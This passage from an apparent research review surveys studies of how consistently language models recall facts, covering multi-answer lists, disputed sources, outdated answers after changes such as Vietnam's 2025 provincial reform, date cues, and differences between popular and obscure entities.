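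Asking several narrower questions and combining the lists can recover some of these omitted answers. Albert-Roulhac had the model split each award question into ten, for example by decade, region or gender. Recall on a set of ten awards rose from 5.5% to 11.8%, while precision fell from 18.2% to 14.1%. F1 increased from 0.07 to 0.11, but the method required ten times as much computation. Bui and colleagues used one general question and five narrower ones, four covering different periods and one covering less prominent or non-Western winners. Their F1 on a similar set of ten awards was 0.25, and it fell to zero when they asked a single question.

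### How a model lists several answers

To list Albania's neighbours, a model has to retrieve several answers without repeating any. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) investigated how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this. The results support a mechanism they call promote-then-suppress, in which the model makes all the answers more probable at every step and then suppresses those already on the list. The alternative they considered was that the model makes only one answer more probable at each step, a different one each time.

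Yan and Jia asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. All three answers were correct for about 70% of countries but only 10% to 15% of artists and actors. Some failures came from strict matching of titles or outdated data. They studied only the fully correct lists, which left at least 100 for each model and topic.

Their main experiment converted the contributions of attention and the MLPs at the last token into scores for the subject and the three answers. A positive score means that a contribution makes a word more probable, and a negative score means that it makes the word less probable. They found the following sequence:

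1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject to the last token.
2. From the middle layers onward, the MLPs promote all three answers, including any that the model has already given.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention suppresses the answers already on the list, and the MLPs reinforce this.

In one example, a model listed Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou as cities in China. Before it gave the second city, the MLPs promoted all three names, and the late layers then suppressed Beijing, which left Shanghai as the most probable answer.

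Yan and Jia used causal tracing to test which parts of the prompt the model's next answer depends on. They added noise to either the subject or the earlier answers. In both cases, restoring the model's internal values at the most important places raised the probability of the next answer by around 55 percentage points. The model therefore depends on both the subject and its earlier answers.

To see what the earlier answers contribute, they developed a method called Token Lens. If p is the weight that an attention head gives to a token and v is the vector it copies from that token, the head's contribution from a chosen set of tokens is

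p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Token Lens combines these contributions across all the heads in a layer and converts the result into word scores. In the late layers, the contributions from the tokens of earlier answers gave those same answers negative scores. Attention to an earlier answer such as "Beijing" therefore makes the model less likely to repeat it.

Yan and Jia then used attention knockout to stop the last token from attending to the earlier answers, and measured how the MLPs' output changed. Without that information, the MLPs suppressed the earlier answers less, as expected, but they also promoted the new answers less. Naming Beijing therefore seems to help the model retrieve Shanghai, and also to keep it from repeating Beijing. If so, a paraphrase that changes the first item on a list could also affect the later ones.

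Promote-then-suppress may also explain why a model can give different correct answers to a question that asks for only one. If the model promotes Greece and Kosovo together, their probabilities may be close, and a small change in wording could change which one ranks first. Yan and Jia didn't test this, since they used only one template for each model and topic. They also tracked only the three answers the model went on to give, so their results don't show that it promotes every correct answer it has learned. And because they left out incorrect lists, their experiments don't explain how a wrong answer such as Turkey gets onto a list.

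Their examples also illustrate a problem with short lists. Asked for three Meryl Streep films, Llama gave *The Devil Wears Prada*, *The Iron Lady* and *Sophie's Choice*, while Mistral replaced *The Iron Lady* with *Kramer vs. Kramer*. All four films are correct answers, but only two appear in both lists. A single model's lists could differ in the same way between two wordings of the question. Comparing lists is therefore fair only if the question asks for all the answers, or if the scoring distinguishes omitted correct answers from false ones.

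### Facts with several documented accounts

Some questions have several answers because sources disagree. Reputable sources differ on whether the abolitionist Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818. Year of birth is a single-answer relation, but a model may have learned both years from its training text.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,094 questions about such facts. They started with web documents that a standard quality filter would discard, because models are less likely to have seen their facts often. Language models searched for documents that gave incompatible answers about the same thing and wrote questions from them. A web search had to find independent support for both answers, and people then reviewed the questions.

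Each model was instructed to give every answer it remembered if reputable sources disagreed. Pan and colleagues counted a reply as complete if it gave all the documented answers, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong one. They tested 32 models, including these.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
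| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest models nearly always gave at least one documented answer but gave both only about half the time. A partial reply can still be correct, however. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as August 26 or August 27, 1910. The models that gave both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A model that gave only the 26th would have answered correctly, but its reply would count as partial. The test is therefore better at measuring whether models report disagreements than whether they know the right answer.

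How often replies were complete also depended on why the sources disagreed. Averaged over all the models, replies were complete for 39% of questions where the sources measured or estimated something differently, and for 31% where they used different definitions or scopes. The rate was 18% both for direct disagreements between reports and for disagreements about timing, which include answers that were correct at different dates.

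How often each account appears in text may affect which ones a model gives. Pan and colleagues counted supporting documents in a public web collection, then estimated how replies varied with each account's count while holding the other count fixed. When the less common account had one standard deviation more support, on a logarithmic scale, the share of complete replies was 15 points higher and the share of partial replies was 15 points lower. The same increase for the more common account was associated with 14 points more partial replies and 10 points fewer failures. More text about the more common account seems to help a model recall the fact without helping it recall that accounts disagree. These are only associations, and the collection may differ from the models' training text.

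Pan and colleagues also compared questions that named the subject with questions that described it. For example, one version of the Mother Teresa question refers to her only as an Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Across eight frontier models, the share of complete replies differed by an average of only 0.65 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though individual replies could change without affecting the average.

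Reasoning before answering usually increased the share of complete replies, by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly reduced it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-2B gave Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1818 but added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it gave only 1818 and stated that official records consistently confirmed it. A test that compared only the main answers would find no inconsistency, because both were 1818. Since Douglass had only one birth year, a model that gave 1817 for one wording of the question and 1818 for another, without mentioning any doubt, would contradict itself even though sources support both years.

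## Facts whose answer changes over time

When a fact changes, a language model may learn both the old answer and the new one, and the wording of the question can determine which it gives. This happens even with facts about prime ministers and star athletes, so obscurity can't be the only cause of inconsistent answers. In a November 2026 test, most of the models that had learned about a recent reform still answered questions that gave no date as if the reform had never happened. Adding a date usually switched them to the new answer.

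### How one question gets several answers

Wikidata lists Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs with dates, including Juventus from 2018 to 2021, Manchester United from 2021 to 2022 and Al-Nassr since 2023. A model's training text includes articles from every stage of his career, and many of them state that he "plays for" a club without giving a date. The relation therefore has several correct objects in that text, although the question "Which club does he play for?" has only one correct answer. Scoring the answers as a set, which works for a country's neighbours, would be a mistake because Juventus is no longer correct.

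A model may give an old answer because the fact changed after its training text was collected. Rewording the question then cannot produce the new answer except by luck. A model may also have learned both answers but assign the old one a higher probability. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, give an example from Llama 2, whose training text ran to September 2022. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7-billion-parameter version named Yoshihide Suga, who had left office in 2021. When they added vectors representing the year 2022 to the model's internal activations as it processed the same question, it correctly named Fumio Kishida. The model had learned about Kishida, but the word "current" was not enough to make it name him.

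A model's answers to questions about the present may not all reflect the same year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the last city to host the Summer Olympics. Each answer implies a year, and the paper reports that no model's answers consistently pointed to a single year. Some of the spread could come from gaps in what the models had learned about particular events, but the same model can still answer two present-tense questions as of different years.

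### Outdated answers about famous entities

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2025), in *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, measured outdated answers with DyKnow, a test of 130 facts: 78 about the heads of state and government of 47 countries, 28 about athletes' teams, and 24 about the leaders of 23 companies and international organisations. They chose large economies, leading athletes and very large companies so that wrong answers would be unlikely to result from the model having rarely encountered the entity. The test retrieves the current and former answers from Wikidata each time it runs.

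They asked 24 models about each fact in three wordings, all in the present tense and without a date. A fact counts as correct if the model gives the current answer in at least one wording. It counts as outdated if the model gives a former answer but never the current one, and as irrelevant if none of the model's answers was ever correct.

To test the effect of names, Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest five variants of each name. Three people reviewed the variants, and the researchers kept three for each name, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo", "Ronaldo" and "CR7". The table below shows some of the results, with separate columns for agreement across names and across wordings of the relation.

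| Model | Correct | Outdated | Irrelevant | Agreement across names | Agreement across relation wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 26% | 42% | 32% | 30% | 11% |
| GPT-J (2021) | 41% | 46% | 13% | 31% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 53% | 39% | 8% | 57% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | 52% | 32% | 16% | 76% | 87% |
| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 57% | 36% | 7% | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct (2024) | 76% | 14% | 10% | 76% | 84% |
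| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 13% | 7% | 91% | 94% |

The accuracy figures are now outdated. The test also compares every model with the same up-to-date list of answers, even though GPT-2 XL, for example, could not have learned who took office in 2023. The figures therefore can't show how often a model chose an old answer over a newer one it had learned.

A model's answers can be consistent without being current. Mistral 7B Instruct never gave the current answer for 48% of the facts, but its agreement across the same three wordings was 87%, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer for many facts.

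Mousavi and colleagues told eight models, including GPT-4 and the two Instruct models in the table, to answer with the name only. All eight were more consistent when the relation was reworded than when the name changed. Of the 16 models without this instruction, 14 showed the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that rewording the question also changed the form of these models' replies, as it seems to have done in MyriadLAMA. The results for the eight models with the instruction are therefore probably a better measure of how consistently models gave the same facts.

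The entities are famous, so obscurity doesn't explain the inconsistency, but some of their names are still rare or ambiguous. "George" could mean many people besides the basketball player Paul George, and "Bengal" is not quite the same place as Bangladesh. Mitsubishi Motors is one company in the Mitsubishi Group, so a model could correctly name different leaders for the two. Mousavi and colleagues don't report how often answers switched between a current and a former holder, so the share of the inconsistency caused by facts changing over time is unknown. They also tried to reduce the inconsistency with entity-aware fine-tuning, which labels entities in additional training text.

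### Outdated and invented answers inside the model

A test must account for when each model's training text ended to separate outdated answers from other errors. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* with 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The questions ask who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They cover only years with a single holder throughout, so each has one correct answer.

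The researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A fact has "drifted" for a model if its holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in their Wikidata snapshot from April 2026. Each answer falls into one of five classes, depending on whether the fact has drifted and what the model answered. The examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the last two columns count the answers in each class.

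| Class | Fact changed since cutoff? | Who the model names | Example | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England, 2014: Carney | 279 | 763 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) | 130 | 545 |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) | 190 | 71 |
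| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) | 165 | 56 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) | 864 | 135 |

For five of the six models, anachronisms outnumbered stale-recall and obsolete-current answers combined. This is partly because most of the facts had not changed, but the cutoff still can't explain most of the former holders these models named. The models also lacked many of the facts altogether. Depending on the model, 46% to 76% of answers were wrong in other ways about unchanged facts, and so fell outside the five classes.

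Elbadry and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a fact had drifted from a model's internal vector at the start of its answer. On facts held back from training, the classifier scored a random drifted fact above a random unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods based on the model's confidence, the likely correctness of its answer or the agreement between repeated answers averaged between 49% and 56%. Agreement doesn't reveal stale recall because the model retrieves the same former holder each time. The model was also more confident in about 31% of these stale answers than in the typical correct one.

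It may seem odd that a model could contain information about a change that happened after its training. One explanation is that it has learned how often a position changes hands. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the probability of a change from the fact's history alone:

1 − e^(−ρt),

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years between the cutoff and the date in the question. A team that changed coach every two years (ρ = 0.5) has a 63% probability of having changed again after two years. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula ranked drifted facts above unchanged ones 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the classifier. The classifier therefore uses more than the rate of change, though it may still be estimating which facts are likely to be out of date.

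Outdated and invented answers also differ inside the model, and a second classifier told them apart 89% to 99% of the time. However, the MLPs contributed to both kinds of answer in nearly the same pattern, which may be why the difference doesn't show in the model's confidence.

Another experiment suggests that current and former officeholders compete during retrieval. Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for stale-recall and correct answers about heads of government, then added this difference while the model answered. The outdated holder's score fell in all five models, while the current holder's score rose or barely changed. Removing the difference changed fewer than 10% of answers in each of the four models they report, so the models don't seem to depend on it in normal use.

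After training on questions such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?", the drift classifier ranked facts about as accurately when the year came first or the phrasing was indirect, with an average change of 3.4 percentage points. The internal signal it uses is therefore fairly stable across paraphrases, but Elbadry and colleagues don't report whether the models' answers were equally stable.

### Learning the new answer but giving the old one

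*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder. It examined cases in which a model had learned the newer holder but favoured the older one when the prompt had no date. Putting a date before the prompt restored the newer holder in 61% to 81% of these cases, and replacing the model's internal values at a single layer switched the answer in 72% to 85%.

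Such cases made up only 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes the researchers kept, according to a summary in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026). Phan and Nguyen's own test found a much stronger preference for the old answer in newer and larger models. The test uses Vietnam's reform of July 1, 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. The reform changed thousands of facts on the same day, and official tables give the correct answers.

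In a typical question, Phan and Nguyen gave a ward's old address and asked which province the ward is in. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. They asked each question in Vietnamese in three forms: with no cue, with "as of" and a month and year, and with a phrase mentioning the 2025 reorganisation. The month was close to the time of the test, so the correct answer was the same in all three. As controls, they used wards whose province had kept its name.

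The 67 models tested had to answer from memory. Twenty, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok-4.7, counted as having learned about the reorganisation because they named only the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question gave no cue, 14 of the 20, including GPT-6, named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52% and Grok-4.7 for 41%. When the question included a date, six models reached 100%.

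Accepting only the new province as correct makes some models look worse than they are. In 70% of its answers to the plain questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change. A reader would learn about the reform from such an answer, but software that takes the first province named would record the old one.

The control questions test whether a date helps a model retrieve the new fact or only prompts it to guess that something has changed. Neither cue changed the accuracy of GPT-6 and several Claude models on these questions by more than three points, which is good evidence that they retrieved the change. When given a cue, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards in a neighbouring province, even though the wards' own province had kept its name. The two models' accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 points.

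Mentioning the reform can also reveal part of the answer. MiniMax-M3 had not met the threshold for having learned the reform, but its accuracy on affected wards rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform. It may have used the hint that provinces had merged to guess a plausible neighbouring province. Adding a date gives no such hint, and it raised the accuracy of MiniMax-M3 and two similar models only to between 1% and 8%. A gain from adding a date is therefore better evidence that a model had learned the new answer but was not using it.

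The old addresses in the questions may themselves have prompted outdated answers. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about new wards whose names had also existed before the reform, without mentioning the abolished district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the old address probably caused much of the problem for these models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names, so its outdated answers did not depend on the address.

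Phan and Nguyen did not examine the models' training text, but older text about the provinces is far more plentiful than newer text. The changes of office-holder in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* date from 2010 to 2024, so many of the newer holders had years of coverage before the models' training ended. The changes to Vietnam's provinces had much less. This could explain why the models favoured the old answer so much more often for the provinces, although the two tests also differ in language, models and scoring.

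Some variation also occurs when the wording stays the same. When Phan and Nguyen asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same plain questions three times, it gave the same type of answer each time for only 56% of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so for at least 80%. A test of paraphrases should therefore also repeat the original wording, to separate the effect of rewording from variation that would have occurred anyway.

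### Where to put the date

Adding the word "currently" to a question can be enough to get an answer for the right period. When Phan and Nguyen added it to questions about uniquely named wards that did not mention the province, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 92% to 100% of answers, about as often as when the question included a date. A prefix with no content had little effect, so the improvement did not come merely from making the question longer.

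A date works less well in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question, than in the question itself. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt for 12 models with reasoning turned off, so the models answered without first working through the question in writing. Ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Moving the date into the question as an "as of" phrase lowered this share in all eight models they compared, by 74 percentage points for GPT-6, though the reduction for HY4 was too small to distinguish from chance.

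With reasoning turned on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Reasoning without a date did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province 51% of the time when it answered directly and 9% when it reasoned first, partly because it then mentioned both provinces more often. Phan and Nguyen also offered six models a tool for looking up the date, but with reasoning off, five never used it. They designed these experiments after seeing their main results, and most cover only 80 wards, so small differences between models mean little.

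Where a date appears in the prompt may matter, because a year can affect the vectors at an entity's name only if it comes before the name. Elbadry and colleagues put the year first and traced its effect with a form of causal tracing. In Llama-2 and Mistral, information about the year reached the entity's name. In the other four models, it gathered at the last token of the prompt, and the vector at the name had almost no effect. The year can therefore influence retrieval at different steps in different models, and no single position is likely to be best for all of them.

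A model can also answer for the wrong period when the question includes a date. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which team Tom Brady played for in 2020. It answered the New England Patriots, but the expected answer was the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. Brady was under contract to the Patriots until March of that year, so a question that specifies only the year can have more than one correct answer.

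Models sometimes favor the newer answer over the older one. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that have since been updated. When the questions named the year of an earlier guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current version. A plausible reason is that there was more text about the newer guidelines, but the models may also have failed to learn which version applied in which year.

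### Paraphrasing the event instead of the question

A model can use a date to select the right answer only if it has linked the fact to that date. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024) tested this link with TimeShift, which finds the date a model associates with an event. They collected more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, each with four paraphrases. They put different dates before each headline, as in "It is 13 April, 2022", and the model's answer was the date that made the whole text most probable. TimeShift selects the year first, then the month and then the day.

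The best model, Gemma-2 27B, chose the correct year for 55.2% of the original headlines. Herel and colleagues report a stability of 39.4%, defined as the share of paraphrases the model dated correctly when it had dated the original correctly. This would mean that more than half of the correct answers became wrong when the headlines were reworded.

That figure is surprisingly low. Events that a model dates correctly in one wording should be easier than average to date in another, so stability would normally be higher than overall accuracy. The lowest stability, 11.1% for a small Qwen model, is even below the 14% expected from guessing among seven years. The published figures may instead be the share of all cases in which the model was right in both wordings. In that case, 39.4/55.2, or 71%, of Gemma-2 27B's correct answers would have stayed correct after rewording. The loss would still be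 substantial, but much smaller than under the paper's definition.

The form of the date also mattered. In a trial, three small models gave the correct year for 31.5% of headlines when the date followed "It is" and for 26.9% when it followed "On". Accuracy was lower for events near the end of the models' training text, where a date would be most useful for telling a new answer from an old one.

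## Consistency and accuracy for popular and obscure entities

Language models are clearly less accurate about obscure entities than about popular ones. Their answers about obscure entities probably also change more often when a question is reworded, but lower accuracy alone would produce much of that difference. The studies below don't establish that a model is less consistent about obscure entities when it is equally accurate about both. Declining to answer, or naming the same big city for every unfamiliar person, can even make a model's answers about obscure entities look more consistent.

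### How accuracy changes with popularity

Mallen and colleagues (2023), who made PopQA, and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answer questions about popular entities more accurately. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Head-to-Tail* with 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics. They ranked entities by measures such as votes or the number of recorded facts, then divided each ranking into three groups with equal total popularity. The top group for films contained only 0.01% of the titles.

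They used each template equally often for all three groups, so a different mix of relations can't explain the results. They also told the models to answer "unsure" when not confident. The table shows the top and bottom groups.

| Model | Entities | Right | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Most popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Least popular | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
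| Llama 2 70B | Most popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Least popular | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |
| LLaMA-33B | Most popular | 26.0% | 72.8% | 1.2% | 74% |
| LLaMA-33B | Least popular | 8.8% | 88.6% | 2.6% | 91% |

All three models were right much less often about the least popular entities, but only GPT-4 declined to answer much more often. It gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities than about popular ones, even though the answers it did give were less reliable.

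An entity can be popular in its field and still be obscure to most people. GPT-4 answered 55% of questions about the middle group of films correctly, but 16% of questions about the top group in academic research. The popularity of the relation mattered less. On the general questions, GPT-4 did somewhat better with common relations than with rare ones (43% against 37%), but ChatGPT did slightly worse (19% against 22%).

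Newer models also have less knowledge of obscure entities. In June 2026, *Beyond Questions* prompted three models to list all the facts they could for 600 entities. A fourth model compared the lists with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages to measure recall (the share of those facts that a list covered) and precision (the share of a list's statements that the sources supported).

| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
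|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 recalled less about obscure entities than about popular ones, but its statements about them were almost as accurate. The prompt may have caused some of the difference in recall, because it told the models that they might know 50 to 100 facts about a very popular subject and only 5 or 10 about a less popular one. The gap between famous and truly obscure entities could be larger, because the test only included entities with at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

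### Always right, sometimes right and never right

When a model is asked the same question in several wordings, it can always answer correctly, repeat one wrong answer, answer correctly only for some wordings, or give different wrong answers. BERT-large did all four on ParaRel. It was always right about the capital of Wales, repeated one wrong developer for Yahoo! Messenger, gave Adriaan Pauw's birthplace correctly for one of three wordings, and named three different wrong developers for iCloud.

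Two of the three subjects with wrong answers are well-known products, so these outcomes don't simply follow popularity.

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large's answers matched in 65.2% of pairs of wordings for facts it got right in at least one wording, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right. But the first group includes both facts it always got right and facts it got right only sometimes.

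BERT-large answered 29.5% of all facts correctly in every wording, which is about 45% of the first group. Its answers to those facts always match, so for the group's average to be 65.2%, its answers to the other 55% must match in about 37% of pairs of wordings.

| BERT-large was right in | Share of facts | Pairs with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording | 29.5% | 100% |
| Some wordings | 36.2% | About 37% |
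| No wording | 34.3% | 48.1% |

The 37% is approximate because the published figures are averages across relations. For all seven models in the study, the same calculation gives a lower match rate for facts the model sometimes got right than for facts it never got right, at roughly 29% to 38% of pairs compared with 40% to 50%. Part of this difference is automatic, because a right answer can never match a wrong one, while several wrong answers can all be the same.

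Consistency should therefore fall at first as entities become more obscure, because the model goes from being right in every wording to being right in only some. It could then level off or even rise once the model is wrong in every wording. ParaRel can't be used to test this prediction, because it divides facts by whether the model answered correctly, not by popularity. Its strong correlation between accuracy and consistency doesn't test the prediction either, because that correlation is calculated across whole relations.

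### Paraphrases of questions about common and less common subjects

*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared consistency on PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, with consistency on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, mostly about better-known subjects.

They asked six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 2, seven paraphrases of each question. A language model then grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If the groups contain n₁, n₂ and so on of the seven answers, the score is

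(n₁/7) ln(n₁/7) + (n₂/7) ln(n₂/7) + …

Li and colleagues call this score memory strength. It is 0 if all seven answers agree, −0.41 if one differs from the other six, and −1.95 if all seven are different. Their highest category runs from −0.25 to 0, so a single different answer excludes a question from it.

For most questions in Natural Questions, all seven answers agreed. PopQA had more questions with lower consistency scores in all six models. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained more about the subjects in Natural Questions.

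This is the most direct evidence here that answers about obscure entities are less consistent, but popularity isn't the only difference between PopQA and Natural Questions. PopQA's questions come from templates for a small number of relations, and some of them, such as those about a person's occupation, can have several correct answers. Li and colleagues paraphrased each question from Natural Questions separately, but they paraphrased each PopQA template once for all its questions, so one poor paraphrase could lower the scores for a whole relation.

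The comparison doesn't control for accuracy, because the score doesn't measure whether the answers are right. This makes the name "memory strength" slightly misleading, since a stable answer may be a guess.

Still, models kept their original answer more often when its score was higher, even after seeing a sentence that contradicted it. Li and colleagues gave each model such a sentence, then asked it to choose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain". GPT-4 kept its original answer for 50% of the questions in Natural Questions and 13% of those in PopQA.

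The order of the options sometimes had a large effect. Llama 2 7B kept its answer on less than 1% of PopQA questions when that answer came first in the list, but on 59% when it came second. GPT-4's figures changed much less, to 49% and 21%, so the difference between its results on the two sets doesn't depend on the order.

### Comparing right answers with right answers

A study would have to compare popular and obscure entities at the same level of accuracy to find out whether obscurity itself makes answers less consistent. One way is to score right and wrong answers separately. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) did this for 26 models in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, but didn't group the questions by popularity.

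They took 3,000 questions from PopQA, Natural Questions and a trivia set, and wrote another 3,000 that no model could answer from its training. Some of the new questions were about future events, such as who would lead a country in 2040, and others were about invented people, such as how many children they had.

After a model answered a question, Zheng and colleagues asked it the same question 20 times in multiple-choice form. The five options were its original answer, three similar alternatives that changed each time, and "unsure". Each model saw four worked examples before the question. The table shows how often models chose their original answer again.

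| Model | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | After answering an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 57% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 93% | 75% | 43% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 85% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20% | 18% | 13% |

Random guessing would score 20%, so Llama 2 7B Chat's scores probably reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format or a tendency to choose "unsure". The other four models were more consistent when they were right. They also repeated most of their wrong answers to real questions, much more often than they repeated their answers to unanswerable questions.

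Invented people are the most obscure subjects possible, since no training text is about them. The low scores in the last column suggest that a model's answers become less stable when it has no information about the subject. The comparison isn't exact, however, because many of the unanswerable questions ask for numbers or dates, where the alternatives may all seem equally plausible.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures show how much a fall in accuracy alone can lower consistency. If the model repeats 85% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, whatever the popularity of the entity, its average consistency depends only on its accuracy. That average will be 82% if the model is right about 90% of popular entities, and 60%, or 22 points lower, if it is right about 10% of obscure ones.

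Scoring right and wrong answers separately removes this effect, but not every difference between the groups. Right answers about obscure entities probably include more lucky guesses, which could make them less stable. Zheng and colleagues' test also repeats the question instead of rewording it, and it always includes the model's original answer among the options, which is help that people rewording a question don't usually give.

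Across the 26 models, those that repeated more of their right answers also tended to repeat more of their wrong ones (correlation 0.78). Larger models repeated more of both. Llama 3 70B Instruct answered 38% of the real questions wrongly and repeated 75% of those wrong answers, so on average it gave a wrong answer and then repeated it 29% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 17% of the time.

### Confident answers and common defaults

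A model can be confident about an obscure entity even when its answers are usually wrong. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, asked three models who directed a film, who performed a song and in which city a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. On average, the films were the most popular subjects and the players the least.

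| Subject | Llama 3 8B: accuracy / confidence | Qwen2 7B: accuracy / confidence | ChatGPT: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 73% / 91% | 43% / 82% | 95% / 99% |
| Songs | 39% / 80% | 26% / 78% | 73% / 95% |
| Basketball players | 13% / 60% | 10% / 75% | 35% / 79% |

Qwen2's accuracy was 33 points lower for players than for films, but its confidence was only 8 points lower. The relations also differ, so popularity may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Within each set, however, accuracy and confidence tended to rise with the subject's popularity. In seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. The models may become more confident because they recognise the subject, even if they don't know the fact.

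Confidence and consistency are different measures, since rewording a question can change the probabilities of all the answers. But if a model strongly prefers a wrong answer, a rewording has to change the probabilities a lot to make another answer the most likely. Wrong answers about obscure entities could therefore be more consistent than the model's low accuracy on those entities suggests.

Ni and colleagues also found that the wrong answers tended to be more popular entities than the right ones. The wrong answers appeared with the subject in fewer Wikipedia articles than the right ones did, so the models were not just choosing the next most closely associated entity. The two smaller models often seemed to name a well-known city as a basketball player's birthplace. Their accuracy correlated more strongly with the popularity of the player's actual birthplace (0.29 and 0.35) than with that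 of the player (0.12 and 0.01). ChatGPT didn't show this pattern.

When a model is asked about a player it doesn't know, it may name the same city in every wording and seem perfectly consistent, or name different cities in different wordings and seem inconsistent. Ni and colleagues used one wording per relation, so their results don't show which happens more often.

### When a model declines to answer

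Refusals can also make a model look more consistent about obscure entities. If "unsure" counts as an answer, a model that gives this answer to every wording of a question has a pairwise consistency of 100%.

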